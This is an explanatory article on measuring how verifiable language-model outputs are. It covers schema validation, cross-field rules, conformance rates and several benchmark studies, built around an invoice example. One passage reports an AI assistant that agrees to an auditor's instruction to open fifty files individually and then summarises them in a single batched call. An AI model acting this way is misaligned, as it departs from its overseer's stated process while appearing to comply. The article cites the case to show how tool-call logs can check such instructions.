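# Measuring the verifiability of language-model outputs by schema conformance and rule satisfaction

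## What verifiability means and which indicators stand for it

Much of what large language models write goes to other software rather than to a human reader. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 10,000 real-world data descriptions, gives web navigation, data extraction and tool use as examples. The receiving program needs its input in a fixed form, so engineers write down what an output must contain and use a second program to check each output against that description. The share of outputs that pass is easy to compute, and researchers and engineers use it to measure how verifiable a model's output is. Whether it is a good measure depends on what "verifiable" means.

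Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the producer can determine, by a stated procedure, whether an output meets its requirements. It therefore depends on the output, the specification and the checking procedure. For example, if the output is "the total is 200" and the specification requires the total to equal the sum of the lines, anyone with the lines and a calculator can check it. If the specification requires only that the total look reasonable, two honest checkers may disagree, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The definition excludes the producer because a person who relies on a model's figures can't verify them from the model's own assurance that they are correct.

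### One invoice, four outputs

Suppose a company receives an invoice with two lines, of 120 and 80, and a total of 200, and uses a model to turn it into JSON. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for data, in which curly brackets hold named fields and square brackets hold lists. A right answer would be:

```json
{"lines": [120, 80], "total": 200}
```

A number is written without quotation marks, because the same digits inside them would be a string, which is text that accounting software will not treat as an amount.

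A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of an output, and the usual language for writing one is JSON Schema. Among the constraints it can express, Geng and colleagues mention the type of a field, the length of a list and a pattern that a string must match. For the invoice a short schema is enough:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "lines": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}},
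    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["lines", "total"]
}
```

A validator is a program that checks an output against a schema and accepts or rejects the output. It works on data, so a parser first has to read the text as JSON. An output conforms to the schema if it parses and the validator accepts it.

This schema doesn't require the total to match the lines, and JSON Schema has no keyword for adding up a list. The company needs a rule, meaning an explicit requirement beyond the schema, that the total equals the sum of the lines. One line of code can test this. A check is any procedure that tests an output against a schema or a rule and returns pass or fail.

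Here are four things the model might return.

| Output | Content | Result of the checks | Do the figures match the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lines 120 and 80, total 200, inside a code fence (the marks that set off code in a chat window) | Does not parse | Yes |
| B | Lines 120 and 80, total "200" as a string | Parses; the validator rejects it | Yes |
| C | Lines 120 and 80, total 210 | Conforms to the schema; breaks the sum rule | No |
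| D | Lines 102 and 80, total 182 | Passes every check | No |

Only D passes every check, and D is wrong. Two digits in its first line are swapped, and someone who reads only the output cannot notice, because 102 and 80 do add up to 182. Only A and B have the right content, and both fail. The four outputs are invented, so they cannot show how often real models make each kind of error. They do show that an output can have either conformance or substantive correctness (content that is right for the task and the source, whatever its form) without the other. Rejecting A and B still makes sense, because an accounting program cannot use a correct total in a file it cannot read.

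### Requirements that someone can check

*Software Requirements Specifications* (1998), a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), counts a software requirement as verifiable only if "there exists some finite cost-effective process" by which a person or machine can check that the product meets it. A check that would occupy a team of auditors for a year would hardly qualify. Requirements such as "works well" and "shall usually happen" are not verifiable because nobody can define "well" or "usually". A
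 verifiable requirement might be that a program produces its output within 20 seconds of an event 60 per cent of the time, and within 30 seconds always. IEEE advises removing or revising a requirement if nobody can devise a method for checking it. A later joint standard has superseded the document, as Packt's *Specifying requirements according to the IEEE standard* notes, but the definition also works for language models, where "write at most 200 words" is a verifiable instruction and "write a clear summary" is not.

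IEEE also lists "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as non-verifiable, on the ground that testing for it is theoretically impossible. Meyer objects to this in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*. Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a general method that decides, for every program, whether it stops, but people can still prove that a particular program stops, and for a loop that counts from 1 to 10 the proof is trivial. Meyer adds that nobody could exhaustively test IEEE's own good example either. A definition of verifiability therefore has to mention the procedure, since testing cannot verify the loop requirement but proof can for many programs. Similarly, a program can fully check whether one model output obeys the sum rule, because the output is a finite text. But "the model always returns a valid invoice" covers outputs that nobody has seen yet, so a pass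 rate from a sample can only estimate it.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) sorts the instructions developers give to models by how verifiable they are. Objective instructions have a true-or-false answer. Some are syntactic, such as valid JSON or a word limit, and others are semantic and take reading comprehension to check. Subjective instructions, such as a constructive tone, have no universal ground truth. The method of checking mattered even for objective instructions. Shergadwala had language models repeatedly judge outputs from two simulated human-resources applications. Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but on word-counting questions the most common justification appeared in as few as about 19 per cent of runs, because the judges reported different counts. Code gives the same count every time, and Shergadwala recommends using it for every deterministic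 check.

Verifiability also depends on what information the checker has. Shergadwala leaves conditional instructions ("if X, do Y") out of the tests because a judge who does not know whether X held cannot tell whether omitting Y was correct. Similarly, output D passes because neither the schema nor the sum rule refers to the invoice. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for checking model output inside database systems, says that most constraints in use likewise check only the output itself, such as its types, ranges and lengths. It also defines grounding constraints, which compare an output with its source. When the model's task is to copy text, the system makes this comparison deterministically by testing whether the output appears word for word in the input. This check would catch D, because the figure 102 does not appear on the invoice. When the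 task is to summarise, Lee and colleagues use a language model or a fact-checking model instead, which makes the verdict uncertain again.

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a product conforms to its written requirements, from validation, which establishes whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. IEEE (2004) makes this distinction for software, and NASA's systems engineering guidance describes it as the difference between showing that "the product was done right" and showing that "the right product was done". Output D passes verification against the schema and the sum rule, but it would fail validation because a company that pays 182 on an invoice for 200 has not got what it needed. JSON terminology can confuse readers here, since a "validator" that performs "schema validation" is doing verification in the engineers' sense.

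The specification can also be wrong. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018) applies the terms "verification" and "validation" to requirements themselves. Verifying requirements confirms that they are well-formed, and validating them confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. The sum rule is well-formed, but if a supplier grants a discount of 10 on an invoice with lines of 120 and 80, the total will be 190, and a faithful copy of the invoice will break the rule. A program that compares outputs with a specification takes the specification as given, and the 1998 IEEE text states that no tool or procedure ensures a specification's correctness.

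Research on search engines uses "verifiable" differently, to mean that a claim's cited source supports it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu and colleagues had people judge citation recall, the share of generated statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Recall averaged 58.7 per cent for Bing Chat and 67.6 per cent for NeevaAI. These figures are not comparable with conformance rates because they measure whether web pages support statements, not whether outputs satisfy a schema or written rule.

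### From the concept to a score and back

Verifiability, like socioeconomic status, cannot be observed and has to be inferred. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from indicators such as income and education, with height, which a ruler measures more or less directly. Operationalising a concept that has to be inferred means choosing observable indicators and a scoring rule to stand for it.

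The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), argued for separating disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted Adcock and Collier's framework to generative AI. The framework starts from a background concept, the loose cluster of meanings a word has. Researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition linked to observable phenomena. They use the definition to build instruments, such as scoring rules or annotator guidelines, and apply these to get measurements. They must then check whether the measurements are informative about the concept. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that broad concepts such as reasoning or creativity need an explicit specification before a benchmark or a model judge measures them.

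The background concept of verifiability covers everything people mean by the word, including citation support. The systematised concept is the definition in terms of output, specification and procedure. The usual indicator is the pass or fail result that a check returns for each output, and the usual score is the conformance rate, the share of a stated set of outputs, attempts or rules that passes the checks. The weak step is the inference from the score back to the concept, such as concluding from a 97 per cent conformance rate that a model's output is highly verifiable.

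Jacobs and Wallach describe a case where the same form of inference did harm. Models in US health care selected patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex conditions. Their designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of care to measure need. But cost also depends on access to care, so a model can predict costs well and still identify needs poorly. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black.

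A common mistake with conformance rates is to treat three quantities as one: whether a requirement can be checked, whether an output passes the check, and whether the output is correct. Checkability depends on the requirement's wording and on the available procedures and evidence, so it is settled before the model writes anything. Passing depends on the output and the check, while correctness depends on whether the output matches the invoice. For example, the sum rule is equally checkable for outputs C and D, and only D passes it, but both outputs are wrong.

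Output C is therefore just as verifiable against the sum rule as D, since anyone can quickly check that 120 and 80 do not add up to 210. A model that returned only outputs like C would have a conformance rate of zero, even though anyone could tell with certainty whether each output met the specification.

A high conformance rate with low verifiability is easier to reach by accident. An empty schema, `{}`, accepts any JSON, so every output that parses conforms to it. Or suppose a company writes ten requirements for its invoice data and has checks for two. If every output passes both checks, the conformance rate is 100 per cent, but check coverage, the share of written requirements that have a check, is 20 per cent. If a second company has checks for all ten and 60 per cent of its outputs pass, its conformance rate is lower, but an outsider can check far more about its data.

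Geng and colleagues compared systems that block, during generation, any token that would break a schema. They calculated a compliance rate for each system, which is the share of the schemas it accepted for which the output conformed. The closed-source systems had very high compliance rates, but they also handled the fewest schemas on all but one of the datasets. Geng and colleagues think this is because the providers support only the features of JSON Schema that they can handle reliably. The compliance rate doesn't show how many schemas a system rejects.

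The conformance rate is still a partial indicator of verifiability, because automatic checks build on each other. A program cannot find the total until the text parses, and it cannot safely compare the total with a sum while the total is a string. Outputs like A and B block checks that C and D allow, so a low schema conformance rate is evidence that automatic checking will be limited. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that researchers have to support with reasoning, and here the degree depends on what else is known. To infer verifiability from a conformance rate, a reader needs the check coverage and some idea of how often the checks err. To infer correctness, the reader also needs the wrong-valid rate, which is the share of all outputs that pass the formal checks and are substantively wrong. Researchers have to make the argument again for each new setting, since Wallach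 and colleagues warn that an instrument well supported in one context may not be valid in another. For example, a rate measured on typed two-line invoices is weak evidence about handwritten invoices with discounts.

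## How schema validation turns an output into a pass or a fail

A program checks a model's output in steps, and an output that fails one step usually doesn't reach the next. If the program records only the final pass or fail, an output with a stray code fence lowers the conformance rate as much as one with a missing total.

The following schema for the invoice is fuller than the earlier one and uses the most common kinds of keyword:

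```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["lines", "total"],
  "properties": {
    "lines": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
    },
    "total": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD"]},
    "number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "issued": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
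    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
  }
}
```

It requires only `lines` and `total`, so outputs A to D may leave out the other four fields.

### The steps in order

The program first isolates the payload, the part of the response that should be data, by removing any code fence or introductory sentence around it. A strict pipeline skips this step and gives the parser the whole response. The parser then tries to read the text as JSON. The share of outputs it can read is the parse rate, which *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) calls JSON Parse Success.

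The validator next checks the root type. A bare `200` is valid JSON, but it fails because the first line of the invoice schema requires an object with named fields. Singh and colleagues likewise reject any output whose top level is not an object or a list.

The validator then applies the remaining keywords, which *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines. An object satisfies `required` if it has every listed field, whatever those fields contain. The `type` keyword restricts the kind of value a field can hold, and `enum` limits it to a fixed list of values. `minimum` sets the lowest permitted number, `minItems` the minimum length of a list, and `maxLength` the maximum length of a string. `pattern` gives a regular expression, a formula describing permitted strings, and the one above permits "INV-" followed by exactly four digits. The validator evaluates each part of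 the schema independently and accepts the output only if every constraint holds, so the order of the keywords doesn't affect the result. The schema-valid rate is the share of outputs the validator accepts.

Cross-field validators run last. They are ordinary code that compares one value with another, for example to check that the total equals the sum of the lines.

Output A fails to parse. B parses but fails the `type` check because its total is a string. C conforms to the schema but breaks the sum rule, and D passes every check. An engineer could therefore report a pass rate of 75, 50 or 25 per cent for this batch, depending on whether a pass means parsing, conforming to the schema, or also satisfying the sum rule.

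A per-field pass rate is the share of outputs in which a particular field meets its own constraints. If `total` fails in a third of outputs and `lines` never does, the engineer knows which instruction to rewrite. Singh and colleagues calculate a similar measure across all fields, called Type Safety, which is the share of values that have the right JSON type. Output B would score two out of three. In their results, though, Type Safety equals the schema-valid rate to three decimal places for each of the ten highest-ranked models. An output that conforms to the schema has every type right, so the two figures would match if every non-conforming output scored zero. A per-field measure adds information only if failed outputs keep their partial scores.

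### What JSON Schema can and cannot express

Some keywords accept more values than their names suggest. Wright and colleagues define `integer` as any number with no fractional part, so 200.0 counts as an integer. They define `minimum` only for numbers, so if the schema gave `total` a minimum and no type, the string "200" would pass. They also note that patterns are not anchored, so a match anywhere in the string is enough. Without the caret and the dollar sign at its ends, the invoice-number pattern would accept "draft INV-12345".

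By default, the `format` keyword only labels a field for other software to use, so `"format": "date"` doesn't reject "next Tuesday". Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format checking off unless someone turns it on, and they report that existing validators differ widely in how much they check, with some checking nothing. Even a full format check covers only the text, so it can reject an email address without an "@" but isn't expected to check whether the mailbox exists.

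JSON Schema cannot express some other requirements at all. Its official guide, *What is a schema?*, explains that a schema cannot state certain relationships between values because it is data and cannot contain arbitrary code. According to the guide, any sufficiently complex format will probably need two phases of validation, one for structure and one for meaning, with the second written in a general-purpose programming language. The sum rule belongs in the second phase. JSON Schema can still express a few relationships between fields. For example, `dependentRequired` can require a currency whenever a discount is present.

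Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a draft for a formal standard, point out that this restriction keeps validation fast and simple, since most keywords can be evaluated without looking at data elsewhere in the same output. Their draft also requires a keyword's result to depend only on the schema and the output. Two people who check the same output against the same schema should therefore get the same verdict, as verifiability by a stated procedure requires. But the invoice is not part of the schema or the output, so no standard keyword can catch output D.

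Two people can still get different verdicts on the same output. If an output gives `total` twice, once as 200 and once as 210, the draft by Dusseault and colleagues leaves the behaviour undefined. The output would pass the sum rule if the parser keeps the 200 and fail if it keeps the 210. Verdicts can also differ because JSON Schema has several versions. According to the *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, at least five drafts describe the language, but the IETF has never issued it as one of its numbered standards documents. A conformance rate is therefore reproducible only if it is reported with the version and the validator. Geng and colleagues specify the Python library `jsonschema`, the 2020-12 draft, and format checks switched on. The maintainers of JSON Schema also publish a test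 suite that developers can use to check whether a validator follows the specification.

### Strict and lenient settings

Four settings commonly change the result: format checking, fence removal, type coercion and the treatment of extra fields. Type coercion converts a value to the expected type before checking it, so the string "200" becomes the number 200. JSON Schema does not allow this because its keywords must not modify the input. Pydantic, a widely used Python library for defining schemas in code, does it by default. Output B therefore fails an ordinary JSON Schema validator but passes Pydantic.

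The table applies three combinations of settings to the same four outputs.

| Settings | Outputs that parse | Outputs that conform to the schema | Outputs that also satisfy the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence removal, no coercion | B, C, D | C, D | D |
| Fence removal only | A, B, C, D | A, C, D | A, D |
| Fence removal and coercion | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |

The final pass rate rises from 25 to 75 per cent without any change in what the model wrote. The lenient rate applies if the company's accounting software removes fences and converts strings, and the strict rate applies if it does neither. The lenient settings let A and B pass, but none of these settings detects the error in D.

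Extra fields matter less often but are harder to notice. JSON Schema accepts fields that the schema doesn't define unless the developer adds `"additionalProperties": false`, and Pydantic ignores them by default. Suppose a model writes `"curency": "XYZ"`. The validator doesn't check the misspelled field against the list of permitted currencies, and because `currency` is optional, it doesn't report that field as missing.

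These defaults affect how to read published results. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) validated thousands of outputs with Pydantic's default settings and found no type errors. The models may still have put quotation marks around some numbers, because Pydantic would have converted and accepted them.

### What 1,126 failures had in common

Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 to learn what a single validity rate doesn't show. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances. For each question, the model listed the entities, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer, with a separate Pydantic schema for each of these three stages. The prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only JSON, without code fences. When validation failed, the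 program sent back the error message and let the model try again up to three times, and every try counted as an attempt.

Each configuration combined a model, a schema version and a dataset. Across the 18 configurations, 1,126 of the 3,997 attempts (28.2 per cent) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of those failures. Excluding that model lowers the failure rate to 9.3 per cent.

Verma then wrote a program that categorizes each failure in two stages. The first stage checks whether the raw text starts with a code fence, has at least 20 characters of prose before the JSON, or repeats the schema instead of supplying data. If none of these applies, the second stage assigns a category based on the error type Pydantic reported, using the most frequent type if there are several.

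| Reason for failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| String does not match its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other parse error | 1 | 0.1% |

Verma compared these categories with human labels twice. In the first sample of 144 failures, the human and the program agreed on 140 (97.2 per cent), but the labelling screen showed the program's answer, and Verma had used this sample to correct the program. Verma then froze the program and labelled 100 more failures with its answer hidden, under a plan registered in advance. Agreement dropped to 69.0 per cent.

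The lower figure reflects the labeller's limits more than the program's. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Pydantic had reported text over its length limit and Verma could not confirm it by reading, because it is hard to see whether a paragraph has 395 or 405 characters. Verma compared all 31 cases with the stored errors and raw outputs and found none in which the program had misapplied its own definitions. However, one person wrote the categories, the program and both sets of labels, so nobody independent has tested whether the categories make sense.

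Grouping the models by their most common failure gives four profiles. The percentages are each model's share of failed attempts under the original schema.

| Most common failure | Models |
|---|---|
| Code fence | Claude Haiku 4.5 (66.1%), Claude Sonnet 5 (21.4%) |
| Pattern | GPT-4o mini (13.6%), GPT-5.6 Terra (5.3%), GPT-5.6 Luna (4.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol (3.5%) |
| Length | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15.7%), Claude Opus 4.8 (4.9%) |
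| Schema returned instead of data | GPT-4o (16.0%) |

GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o have similar failure rates, but each needs a different remedy. Stripping code fences would not reduce the failure rate of any of them. The mix of failure types is less certain for the best models, because it is based on nine failures for GPT-5.6 Sol and thirteen for Opus 4.8. The mix also varies by task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 21 to 22 per cent of the time on both datasets, but code fences accounted for 81.4 per cent of its failures on HotpotQA and 25.0 per cent on FinanceBench.

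### What the code fence was hiding

A line of code can remove a code fence, but many of the fenced outputs Verma tested also had other faults. When Verma removed the fences from all 681 and validated the outputs again, only 327 (48.0 per cent) passed. The other 354 had a further fault, which was a length violation in 327 cases. Only two models produced fences. With the fences removed, 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs passed, compared with 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640. Counting the outputs that passed without their fences as successes would lower the overall failure rate from 28.2 to 20.0 per cent.

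A parser that fails on the first character cannot report any faults hidden after it. All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts had a fence despite the instruction, so the error message it received was about invalid JSON, not length. The model corrected nearly all of these outputs in later attempts. In 24 cases it used up its retries, and each ended on a length violation that was already present under the fence in the first attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, so that the model is told about the length violation sooner, but did not test whether this helps.

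Hidden faults can also distort comparisons between prompts. When Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to Haiku 4.5's prompt, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0 to 25.0 per cent, while failures labelled as length violations rose from 14.4 to 22.7 per cent. With the length violations hidden by fences included, the rate was 37.8 per cent before the change and 36.9 per cent after, so the rise in labelled failures is not evidence that the new prompt made the model write longer text. The trial was small and used different mixes of questions, so it cannot show which prompt is better.

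### Limits and patterns that nobody needed

Some failures come from the schema more than from the model. Verma's original schema capped a notes field at 250 characters and two other text fields at 400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded these limits 18 times, often narrowly, with notes of 251 to 315 characters. When Verma raised the caps to between 800 and 1,200 characters and validated the same 178 stored outputs again, failures dropped from 28 (15.7 per cent) to 10 (5.6 per cent). The lower rate is fairer if the developer chose the original limits arbitrarily, but a 251-character note is a real failure if it has to fit in a database column that holds only 250.

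The identifier pattern caused a similar problem. It required a lower-case letter followed by 2 to 30 lower-case letters, digits or underscores. When asked for the identifier of an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name but fails because it begins with a digit. As Verma notes, `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, although the task gave the model no instruction to choose that version over any other. The validator applied the pattern correctly, but the pattern did not allow for street addresses.

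Verma tried a looser pattern, which allowed a leading digit, on two GPT-5.6 models. The number of identifiers rejected for a leading digit fell from four to zero. Identifiers that were too long still failed, four before the change and ten after, because the pattern kept its 31-character limit. These counts are too small to measure an effect, but they illustrate that an engineer who sees only "pattern failed" cannot tell whether to allow more kinds of characters or longer strings. Verma recommends putting length limits in their own keyword so that the error shows the cause.

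Verma also wrote four cross-field checks, such as whether a stated count of facts matches the number of facts listed, and found no violations. But Pydantic runs these checks only on outputs that have passed every field-level check, and 1,122 of the 1,126 failed attempts never reached the cross-field checks. The result therefore doesn't show whether those outputs had consistent counts.

The overall rates do not generalise far. Verma wrote the schemas, and the experiment with length limits shows how much one author's choices can shift the results. Verma tested only two companies' models, used the first questions in each dataset instead of a random sample, and called most models by names that the provider may later point to a different version. Verma also left out constrained decoding, which blocks schema-breaking tokens as the model writes, and did not examine whether the answers were correct.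 The findings about hidden faults and length limits are more reliable than the rates because they come from checking the same stored outputs in two ways. Verma released those outputs, and rerunning the validation on them reproduced every recorded verdict.

### Battery passports checked at three levels

Cross-field checks found nothing in Verma's study, but they rejected almost all the regulatory documents that models wrote in *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026). The European Union's Battery Regulation introduces digital passports that record what a battery contains and how to recycle it. The researchers gave five models the data for one industrial battery and asked for the passport's section on materials in the Asset Administration Shell (AAS), a format manufacturers use to exchange product data. They ran four versions of the prompt 20 times on each model,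 which produced 400 documents.

Every document was checked for valid JSON, then against the official AAS schema, and then with a full validator that adds rules about how a document's parts relate to each other.

| Model | Valid JSON | Conforms to the schema | Passes the full validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.5% | 78.8% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.0% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
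| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.5% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| All models | 82.2% | 63.2% | 3.2% |

The schema accepted 253 documents and the full validator accepted 13. A company that stopped at schema validation would have believed that most of its passports were ready to use. Which model looks best also depends on the validation step. Llama 3.1 8B passes the JSON and schema checks most often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes the full check most often, even though it produced valid JSON less often than three of the other four models.

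One added rule requires each element's short name, its `idShort`, to be unique. JSON Schema's `uniqueItems` cannot enforce this because it compares whole items, so two elements with the same name but different contents pass. The full validator also rejects properties that the format does not permit. Bücheler and colleagues do not break the failures down by rule, but they list unexpected properties among the most frequent problems, so rejecting them probably explains part of the gap.

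Schema conformance varied widely with the prompt. It was 98 per cent with a prompt that added the text of the regulation and 90 per cent with one that named only the required part of the format. It fell to 60 per cent when the prompt added extraction rules and a list of mandatory data, and to 5 per cent when it contained annotated legal text and the full official template. Even so, the models almost always included the required information. The study does not establish why the longest prompt did so badly. Truncation may be part of the reason, since the researchers cut outputs off at about 32,000 tokens and a document without its closing brackets cannot be parsed.

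Bücheler and colleagues describe their cases as few and theoretical. They used data for a single battery, and three of the five models date from 2024. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how current models would handle a manufacturer's real records. The gap between the schema and the full validator depends less on the models' age, because it also reflects how many of the format's rules the schema leaves out.

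## Turning written rules into checks

A schema leaves out many requirements that people write down, such as word limits, sums, company policies and instructions about how to do the work. Before programmers can check one of these requirements, they must decide what information the check needs, which also determines who can repeat the check.

### What a check needs to see

A program can check some rules using only the output's text. Suppose the company also asks the model for a payment reminder of at most 50 words that includes the invoice number. The program splits the reminder at spaces, counts the pieces and searches for the number. The rule doesn't specify how to count words, so the programmer has to choose a method. "INV-0042 is overdue" has three words if split only at spaces and four if also split at hyphens, so a reminder close to the limit could pass under one method and fail under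 the other.

The sum rule concerns the relation between two fields, so its check needs the parsed output:

```
function check_sum(invoice):
    expected = 0
    for each amount in invoice.lines:
        expected = expected + amount
    if |invoice.total - expected| < 0.005:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The function rejects output C and accepts output D. It allows a difference of less than half a cent because most programming languages store decimals in binary, where 0.1 + 0.2 is very slightly different from 0.3. An exact comparison would reject some correct invoices.

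Other rules need outside data, such as a catalogue, a policy or the source document. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) gives an example from work on reports about damaged medical devices. The source contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the date 2024-11-03, while the output contains BF-1HTJO and 03.11.2024. The checking program accepts the date because it is the same day in another format. It flags the identifier, which ends in the letter O instead of a zero. The program must read the second date with the day first, or it would interpret it as 11 March and raise a false alarm. It also has to compare the right fields. If a model wrongly gave 80 as the total of an invoice that contains an 80 elsewhere, a search of the whole invoice would miss the error.

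Finally, some rules concern the process that produced the output. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually with its Read tool. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files with a single batched call. A program can check this instruction by searching the log of the assistant's tool calls for a separate Read call for each file.

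Anyone who has the output can repeat the word count and the sum. Repeating the identifier check also requires the source document, and repeating the file check requires the log, which an outsider may not be able to get.

### Instructions with checks written in advance

The benchmarks IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) and IFBench (Pyatkin et al., 2025) measure how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Designers of such benchmarks choose a fixed set of constraints and write a validator for each one in advance, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) explains. For example, the validator for "use at least N words" counts the words and compares the count with N. Each prompt comes with a record of its constraints and their values, which the program uses to select the validators to run on the answer before it calculates a score.

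This design leaves out instructions that require interpretation to check, such as writing in a warm tone or explaining something clearly. It also leaves out checkable instructions that nobody put on the list. Su and colleagues point out that checks written for one benchmark's instruction types do not apply to others. The checks may also cover only part of a prompt. If the prompt asks for a poem of at least 100 words about autumn, 100 words about tax will pass the length check.

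### Breaking an instruction into constraints

NSVIF, the system that Su and colleagues built, generates checks for instructions that nobody has prepared for. It treats instruction following as a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which an output must satisfy a set of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the instruction is "Write a polite reminder of at most 50 words that gives the invoice number or the due date." A language model lists the constraints and writes a formula that connects them:

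`length AND polite AND (number OR date)`

The model then classifies each constraint as logical, if code can check it, or semantic. It writes a short Python program for each of the three logical constraints here, and a prompt for a language model to judge politeness. If a program crashes, the model has three attempts by default to repair it. If they all fail, NSVIF uses a language model to check that constraint too. Finally, the logic solver Z3 combines the verdicts. A polite 45-word reminder with a due date but no invoice number satisfies the formula. At 60 words it would fail, and NSVIF would report length as the violated constraint.

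Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs written for English writing instructions, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted outputs that follow their instructions) and recall (the share of instruction-following outputs that the verifier accepts). With GPT-4.1, NSVIF scored 94.8 per cent, against 69.1 per cent when the same model judged each output as a whole. GPT-4.1 alone accepted 347 of the 429 outputs that did not follow their instructions, while NSVIF accepted 23. In those 23 cases, GPT-4.1 had altered the output while passing it to the checking code, so the code tested the wrong text.

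When a language model checked every constraint separately and Z3 combined the verdicts, F1 was 84.0 per cent. Splitting up the instruction therefore accounts for about 15 points of the improvement, and using code accounts for about 11.

With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, however, NSVIF scored 37.3 per cent, well below the plain judge's 66.6. The model put constraints in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tried to check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". The test also used only two kinds of semantic constraint, topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because they were the least subjective. The results are therefore weak evidence about more subjective instructions such as "be clear".

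Naming the violated constraint also helps a model repair its output. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 NSVIF's explanations for nine instructions it had failed to follow, and it produced an acceptable output for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that the output had failed, it still failed on three of the nine after 15 rounds.

### Rules written by experts

NSVIF relies on a model to extract the rules from the prompt. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, instead have experts write them, in a language called ESL. Singapore's railway regulations, for instance, forbid chewing gum on railway premises. An expert defines two predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a person, and describes each in plain words. The rule is then:

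`InRailway(x) ⇒ NOT ChewGum(x)`

The checking program, RvLLM, first has a language model read a scenario and label each predicate true, false or unknown for each person. In one scenario, Alex is chewing gum on a train when it flies out onto a stranger's shirt. The predicate "on railway premises" is true for both people, while "chewing gum" is true for Alex and unknown for the stranger. The program then applies every rule whose conditions are true. For Alex, the rule implies "not chewing gum", which contradicts the scenario, so the program reports a violation. It reports no violation for the stranger, because whether the stranger is chewing gum is unknown.

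RvLLM can also test a model's answers against their consequences. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. A rule about multiplying by positive numbers then implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. The program asks the model whether this is true, and an answer of no contradicts the first answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 railway scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. Adding RvLLM increased the share of violations detected by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. This share could not have fallen, because they counted a violation as detected if either the model or RvLLM found it. For the same reason, false alarms could not fall, and they rose for six of the 13 models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to mistakes in reading the scenarios. The 24 safe scenarios were too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

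The semantic integrity constraints of Lee and colleagues, mentioned earlier for their grounding checks, let people who write database queries attach requirements to any step a language model carries out. The table illustrates the six classes of constraint with examples from their paper.

| Class | Example | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A summary has fewer than 1,000 characters | Code |
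| Inclusion or exclusion | A medical history leaves out test results | Code for fixed words and patterns; a language model for topics |
| Grounding | Extracted lab results appear in the patient's record | Code for copied text; a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a sepsis prediction is valid | A language model |
| Relevance | An extracted history is medical and not social | A language model |
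| Assertion | Every web address in a report leads to a valid website | Any test the user supplies |

A grounding constraint on one step also applies to the steps before it. If one step extracts a patient's history from the record and the next summarises it, a grounding constraint on the summary makes the system check both steps, because a faithful summary of an invented history would otherwise pass.

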